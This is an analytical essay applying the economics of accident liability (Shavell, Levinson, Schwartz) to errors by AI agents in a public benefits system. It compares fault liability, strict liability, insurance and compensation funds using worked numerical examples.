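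The economist Steven Shavell, the model's best-known proponent, assumes in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) that someone who might cause an accident can make it less likely by spending money on precautions. Society's goal is to minimise the cost of precautions plus the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

In the benefits example, the agent's mistake costs the households €4.8 million. Suppose an untested agent has a 10% chance of failing like this, and a €200,000 test on past cases would cut the chance to 2%. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured how often authorities' agents fail on this scale.

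| Precaution | Cost | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 10% | €480,000 | €480,000 |
| Test on past cases | €200,000 | 2% | €96,000 | €296,000 |
| Test plus a second, independent test | €300,000 | 1% | €48,000 | €348,000 |

The first test prevents €384,000 of expected loss and is worth its cost. The second costs another €100,000 and prevents only €48,000 of expected loss, so under the model it is not worth its cost, even though it would make the agent safer.

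Some readers will dislike that result because the model counts a euro lost by a poor family the same as a euro spent by a ministry. Shavell leaves the distribution of money out of the analysis because taxes and benefits can correct it, but that assumption is awkward when the accident is a failure of the benefits system.

The authority compares its own costs, not society's. It chooses its spending on care, c, to minimise

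c + q × p(c) × min(L, A)

Here p(c) is the chance of harm at that level of spending, L is the loss, q is the share of the loss that victims claim and prove, and A is the most the authority could have to pay. The term min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and that limit. If victims recover everything and the authority can pay, its costs match society's, and it runs the test.

### When victims recover only part of the loss

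If the households recover only 20% of their losses, the test saves the authority €76,800 but costs €200,000, so the authority skips it. The households would have to recover about 52% of their losses for the test to pay for itself.

Nobody knows the true share for harm by AI agents, but it could easily be below 52%. A household that has lost €1,200 will not spend €2,000 on a lawsuit. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) cites several estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

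Shavell gives an example of what society loses when victims do not sue. An accident causes a loss of 100, a lawsuit costs 200, and a precaution costing 1 would cut the chance of the accident from 100% to 1%. No victim sues, so nobody takes the precaution, and society loses 100. If victims did sue, the precaution, the remaining accidents and the lawsuits would together cost only 4 on average.

Uncertainty about the cause can also reduce what a supplier pays. Suppose the logs are gone, and a court finds a 40% chance that the supplier's model caused a household's loss and a 60% chance that bad register data did. If the court requires more than 50%, the supplier pays nothing, in this case or any like it. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. This restores the supplier's reason to be careful, if the court can estimate the probability.

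A legislature could also multiply the damages. If only one household in five succeeds, awarding each successful household five times its loss restores the full incentive, so the average award would be €6,000. For benefits, it would be simpler to pay every affected household a flat sum without waiting for claims. Shavell argues that using averages weakens incentives only a little when people choose their precautions without knowing how much any particular victim would lose.

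### When the supplier cannot lose much

A supplier whose contract caps its liability at €300,000 would save only €24,000 in expected payments by running the test, so it also skips the test. The test would pay for itself only if the cap were at least €2.5 million. A small company with few assets has the same weak incentive even without a cap, because bankruptcy limits what it would have to pay.

The authority could pay the supplier to run the test. If it expected to bear the whole €4.8 million, it would pay up to €384,000 more for a tested agent. Shavell similarly argues that consumers' willingness to pay for safety can replace liability if they know how risky each product is. But an authority often cannot tell a well-tested agent from a badly tested one. And if it expects to compensate only 20% of the losses, it will pay at most €76,800 more. The authority and the supplier can divide the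 compensation by contract, but this gives them no financial reason to prevent losses that neither will pay for.

### Fault or strict liability

Under strict liability, an authority pays for the harm its agent causes whether or not it tested the agent, so it weighs the cost of a test against the harm the test would prevent, as society would. Under fault liability, an authority that runs the test owes nothing if the courts accept the test as sufficient care.

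This can make fault liability the stronger incentive. Under a fault rule, the test removes the €480,000 of expected liability instead of reducing it to €96,000, so it pays for itself once households recover about 42% of their losses. However, households usually recover less under a fault rule because they have to prove that the authority was careless. If they would recover 60% under strict liability and 35% under fault liability, the authority runs the test only under strict liability.

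Fault liability also requires the court to know which precautions were worth taking. The court may be able to tell whether the authority ran a test, but not how carefully someone worded the agent's instructions or whether staff took its warnings seriously. Strict liability rewards these precautions too, because the authority saves money whenever it prevents harm, even if no judge could have identified the precaution.

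Strict liability also affects how much the authority uses the agent. Suppose using it for another benefit with the same risks would save €250,000 in staff time. After paying €200,000 for a test, an authority under fault liability is €50,000 better off and goes ahead. But €96,000 of expected losses remain after the test, and the new households bear them, so society is €46,000 worse off. Strict liability would make the authority count those losses too.

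A household can do little to stop an agent from misreading its income, so the usual objection to full compensation, that victims who expect it become careless, is a minor worry here.

### Making someone else pay

Shavell argues that vicarious liability makes sense when the person who causes the harm cannot pay for it or does not understand the risk, and someone else can control that person. An AI agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay. If its operator has to pay instead, the operator has a reason to demand tests, buy a safer agent or delay the launch.

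Some scholars think liability could influence the software directly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that AI agents respond to fines, seizure of assets and damage to their reputation if these affect their goals and the agents learn of them while working. The paper comes with an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. Such penalties might matter when an agent could finish a task sooner by breaking a rule. They do not help with the benefits example, because an agent that reads annual income as monthly has not weighed any consequences.

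If the official who approves the agent is personally liable for at most €5,000, the test saves them €400 in expected payments, or almost nothing if their employer normally pays. The official does not pay the €200,000 for the test, so €400 might be enough to make them ask for it. But fear of liability may also lead them to refuse any agent.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance makes more money available to victims, but its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can tell if the authority tested the agent. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit, full cover for the €4.8 million would cost €480,000 for an untested agent and €96,000 for a tested one. If the insurer can tell, it can charge €384,000 less for a tested agent, which gives the authority a good reason to spend €200,000 on the test. If it cannot, it charges everyone the same and the authority saves €200,000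 by skipping the test, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Compulsory insurance can make agents less safe. A supplier with assets of €3 million and no cap on its liability would run the test, because doing so would cut its expected payments by €240,000. If the law then made it buy full cover at a flat premium, it would stop testing. It would keep testing only if it had to pay at least the first €2.5 million of any loss itself.

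A compensation fund can pay households without anyone working out who made the mistake, which may be the best arrangement for victims. But a fund financed by taxpayers, like the Dutch childcare scheme, gives suppliers no reason to test their agents. A flat levy on each agent does little better, although it may discourage some uses. To encourage safer agents, the fund would have to charge more for riskier ones or recover its payments from whoever caused the harm.

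*Acting with AI* (2026) says that insurance determines who pays but not who is responsible or why. It warns that insurance risks moral hazard unless liability also depends on whether someone verified the agent's limits, made its reliability clear and kept its actions tied to real data.

| Rule | Share of losses the payer faces (q) | Most it can pay (A) | Incentive to take care | Incentive to limit use |
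|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Lower, since victims must prove carelessness | The payer's assets | Good for precautions a court can check | Weak |
| Strict liability | Higher | The payer's assets | Good for all precautions | Strong |
| Vicarious liability | Depends on proving the agent's error | The operator's assets | Good for precautions the operator controls | Fairly strong |
| Personal liability | Near zero if the employer pays | A few thousand euros | Some, if the check costs the official little | Often too strong |
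| Compulsory insurance | Depends on the liability rule | At least the sum insured | Good only if premiums reflect precautions | Good only if premiums rise with use |
| Compensation fund | High for victims, possibly zero for suppliers | The size of the fund | Good only if contributions reflect risk | Good only if contributions rise with use |

Strict liability for the operator, with insurance that rewards precautions, seems best in theory, but it depends on an insurance market that hardly exists yet.

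### The market for insuring agents

According to several recent papers, insurers are likely to push developers towards safer designs, as car insurers once pushed for airbags. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how much an agent can do by itself and basing premiums on the result. A highly autonomous agent in a sensitive field would cost more to insure unless it had safety mechanisms, and regulators could require minimum cover. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares this with cyber insurance, where broad, expensive policies gave way to specialised ones that require particular security controls.

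*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) treats cyber insurance as a warning. Insurers and their customers sometimes rely on lawyers rather than safety engineers to limit liability, and they suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper recommends mandatory disclosure, clearer statutory liability and a government database that accepts anonymous incident reports. It opposes giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for certification.

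Another argument for strict liability is that it gives operators less reason to bury findings about why an agent failed. Under a fault rule, an honest report on the failure may cause the operator to lose the case. If the operator has to pay anyway, it risks less by investigating, although the report could still embarrass it or expose it to a fine.

Insurers also need to estimate losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) criticises earlier proposals for leaving that estimate outside the contract. It tries to derive expected losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting in which it works and what its customers stand to lose. That is the right kind of data, but insurers can learn little from a log of ordinary errors about a rare mistake that affects every file. If fifty authorities use the same model, they may all make the same mistake in the same week, so an insurer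 cannot spread that risk as it spreads the risk of house fires.

By August 2026, many insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks from coverage (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the new exclusions to cause disputes. Older policies are not much clearer, since insurers did not write them with agents in mind (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Most do not mention AI, and a think tank has warned brokers that claims may also end in disputes (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

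Other companies see an opportunity in insuring AI agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million. It plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. An insurer that watches an agent this closely can reward precautions, which an insurer without such monitoring cannot do. But $10 million would pay for only about two failures like the one in the benefits example. If a legislature made insurance compulsory today, authorities might not be able to buy enough of it unless the state covered the largest losses.

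### Which designs each rule rewards

A staged release is cheap and can prevent most of the harm. If the authority first uses the untested agent on 200 households and finds any serious mistake before continuing, a failure would cost €240,000 instead of €4.8 million, and the expected loss would fall by €456,000. Even if households recover only 20% of their losses, the authority would save €91,200 in expected compensation, which may be more than the delay costs. Weak liability rules discourage expensive precautions first, so an authority that skips a €200,000 test may still release its agent in stages.

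The supplier with the €300,000 cap has much less reason to suggest this. Its expected payment falls only from €30,000 to €24,000, because it would not have paid for most of the larger loss. Under a cap, the supplier gains something by making failure less likely but almost nothing by making it less severe.

Reversible actions raise the same problem. An agent could notify a household and wait 30 days before stopping its benefit. If half the households corrected the mistake in time to avoid any loss, the remaining loss would be €2.4 million. The authority would save a great deal under strict liability, but the supplier's expected payment would not change. Whoever bears the larger loss should therefore decide how quickly the agent may act.

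Fault liability works well for encouraging narrow permissions. A judge can easily understand that an agent meant to check incomes didn't need the power to stop payments, and an insurer can check the agent's permissions before setting a premium. The scoped mandates that Estonia plans could give judges and insurers similar limits to check for agents that citizens use.

Courts will find it harder to decide when an agent should have stopped and asked for help. Stopping more often prevents some mistakes but leaves more of the work to staff. Suppliers may prefer an agent that rarely stops because it looks better in a demonstration. Strict liability gives the operator a reason to look for the right balance without requiring a judge to determine it. The agent's output alone is not enough to decide when it should stop, because a language model can produce a wrong figure without any sign of doubt.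 The operator can add a fixed rule, such as requiring an official to check any income more than five times last year's.

### Whether governments respond to payouts

The model assumes that whoever chooses the precautions wants to save money. A company's owners lose money when it pays damages, but a minister loses none when the government does. Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, argues that governments respond to political incentives instead of market ones.

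In a country with a million taxpayers, the €4.8 million comes to €4.80 each, and few will notice. The €200,000 test comes out of this year's budget, while the failure may happen after the next election. If voters like a tough approach to benefit fraud, a government may even accept paying occasional compensation. Levinson thinks making governments pay could be as likely to have perverse effects as good ones.

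*In Defense of Making Government Pay* (Gilles, 2001) replies that damages also have political effects. A lawsuit can bring bad publicity, reveal what officials knew and establish who was at fault. This seems right for a public trial but much less so for a confidential settlement. If it is the publicity that changes behaviour, the law should require authorities to publish what they paid and why.

Payouts can also hurt a government politically because it cannot spend the same money on services that voters want. How much this matters depends on the amount. Joanna Schwartz, the law professor who found that police officers almost never pay damages themselves, told CBS News that payouts in police misconduct cases are below 1% of local government budgets in most places. For an authority that spends €1 billion a year, the full €4.8 million would be less than 0.5% of its budget.

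Levinson's argument means that a legislature cannot assume that a rule that makes companies careful will also make a ministry careful. Payouts still serve a purpose, because the households need the money whatever effect it has on the minister.

### What police budgets show

The best evidence comes from *How Governments Pay* (Schwartz, 2016), which examined how 100 American jurisdictions pay for lawsuits against their police. Many scholars had assumed that governments nearly always paid from their general funds and that charging the police budget would make forces more careful.

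The first assumption was wrong. Of the 62 largest forces, 36 contributed to the cost of payouts. But payouts had no financial effect on many of these 36, because the government gave them money for lawsuits, took back whatever they did not spend and covered any excess. Schwartz concluded that payouts had no financial consequences for at least 60% of the largest forces.

The same could happen with an AI agent. Suppose a finance ministry gives a benefits authority €1 million a year for claims, takes back any savings and pays for any overrun. If the authority spends €200,000 on testing the agent, it gets none of the savings, even though it appears to pay for its own mistakes. It has an incentive to make the agent safer only if it keeps part of what it saves and loses something when it overspends.

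Smaller towns that buy outside insurance came under more pressure, even if their police contributed nothing to the premiums. An insurer in Idaho told counties to meet eight conditions in their jails, including having at least two officers on duty, or have their cover cut from $3 million to $1 million. Thirty-six of the 44 counties complied, and the rest seem to have been too small or short-staffed to do so. In Lincoln Heights, Ohio, the insurer raised the police premium to more than 10% of the force's $800,000 budget, and the village disbanded its sixteen-member force.

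Nobody can disband a national benefits authority this way, and it may have no outside insurer. A government could create similar pressure with an internal insurance pool that charges authorities according to risk and refuses to cover untested agents. The pool would need to be independent enough to refuse a ministry that has promised savings.

Even in the police cases, the effect on conduct is uncertain. Schwartz asked officials from five forces that paid claims from their own budgets whether this influenced them. Two said it encouraged them to reduce risks, and three said they would have tried to do so anyway. Schwartz states that the study cannot prove that forces change their behaviour when they have to pay. Comparable forces are hard to find, and many do not collect consistent data on complaints or the use of force.

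Nobody has measured whether strict liability, fault liability or insurance leads public authorities to test their AI agents more, limit the agents' permissions or release them more slowly.

### Too much caution

Liability can also make authorities too cautious. Serkin (2006), writing about compensation for land-use regulation, argues that American local governments are risk-averse and may be afraid to act if they face a large judgment. Serkin also notes that neighbouring communities can benefit from a local government's regulations without paying for them, and proposes reducing the compensation that local governments owe and letting them claim payment for benefits to their neighbours.

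Reducing compensation would be a poor solution for benefit errors. A town may struggle to absorb a €4.8 million loss, but a family on a means-tested benefit would struggle much more with €1,200. Insurance or a shared pool can protect the town without leaving the family to pay. Serkin's point that authorities aren't paid for the good they do is harder to dismiss. If an agent decides claims in two days instead of six weeks, claimants gain, but that gain doesn't appear in the authority's accounts. An authority that pays for every mistake and receives nothing for faster decisions may use agents too little.

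Gilles does not think over-deterrence is a concern in the police cases, because officers and forces there are liable only for egregious conduct, and the right amount of that is zero. This argument does not extend to AI agents, because an authority that insisted on zero mistakes could not use either an agent or a human clerk.

Compensation can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the case. *Defending Qualified Immunity*, a law review article, argues that making employers pay encourages them to train their staff, but that the money probably comes from cuts to public services. Schwartz mentions that Chicago apparently reduced screening for lead paint to pay for claims against its police. If a benefits authority paid the 4,000 households by dismissing the staff who handle appeals, its next mistake would take longer to correct.

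Unclear fault rules cause a different kind of waste. Someone who does not know how much care a court will require may take excessive precautions, as Shavell shows, and some of them may not improve safety. Suppose an authority has tested its agent but would expect to lose €96,000 if a court found the test inadequate. A €20,000 law firm report that lowers the chance of that finding from 30% to 5% reduces the authority's expected losses by €24,000, so the authority buys it even though it makes the agent no safer. Clear standards would remove most of the reason to buy the report.

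Strict liability only for software could also keep a worse system in place. Suppose an authority's clerks wrongly stop 300 benefits a year, an agent would wrongly stop 200, and each mistake costs the household €1,200. If the authority must compensate households for all of the agent's mistakes but only half of the clerks', it pays €240,000 with the agent and €180,000 with the clerks. Keeping the clerks saves the authority €60,000 but harms 100 more households. Ayres and Balkin's principle of equal care should therefore apply in both directions, so that the authority owes the same compensation whether a clerk or an agent wrongly stopped the benefit.
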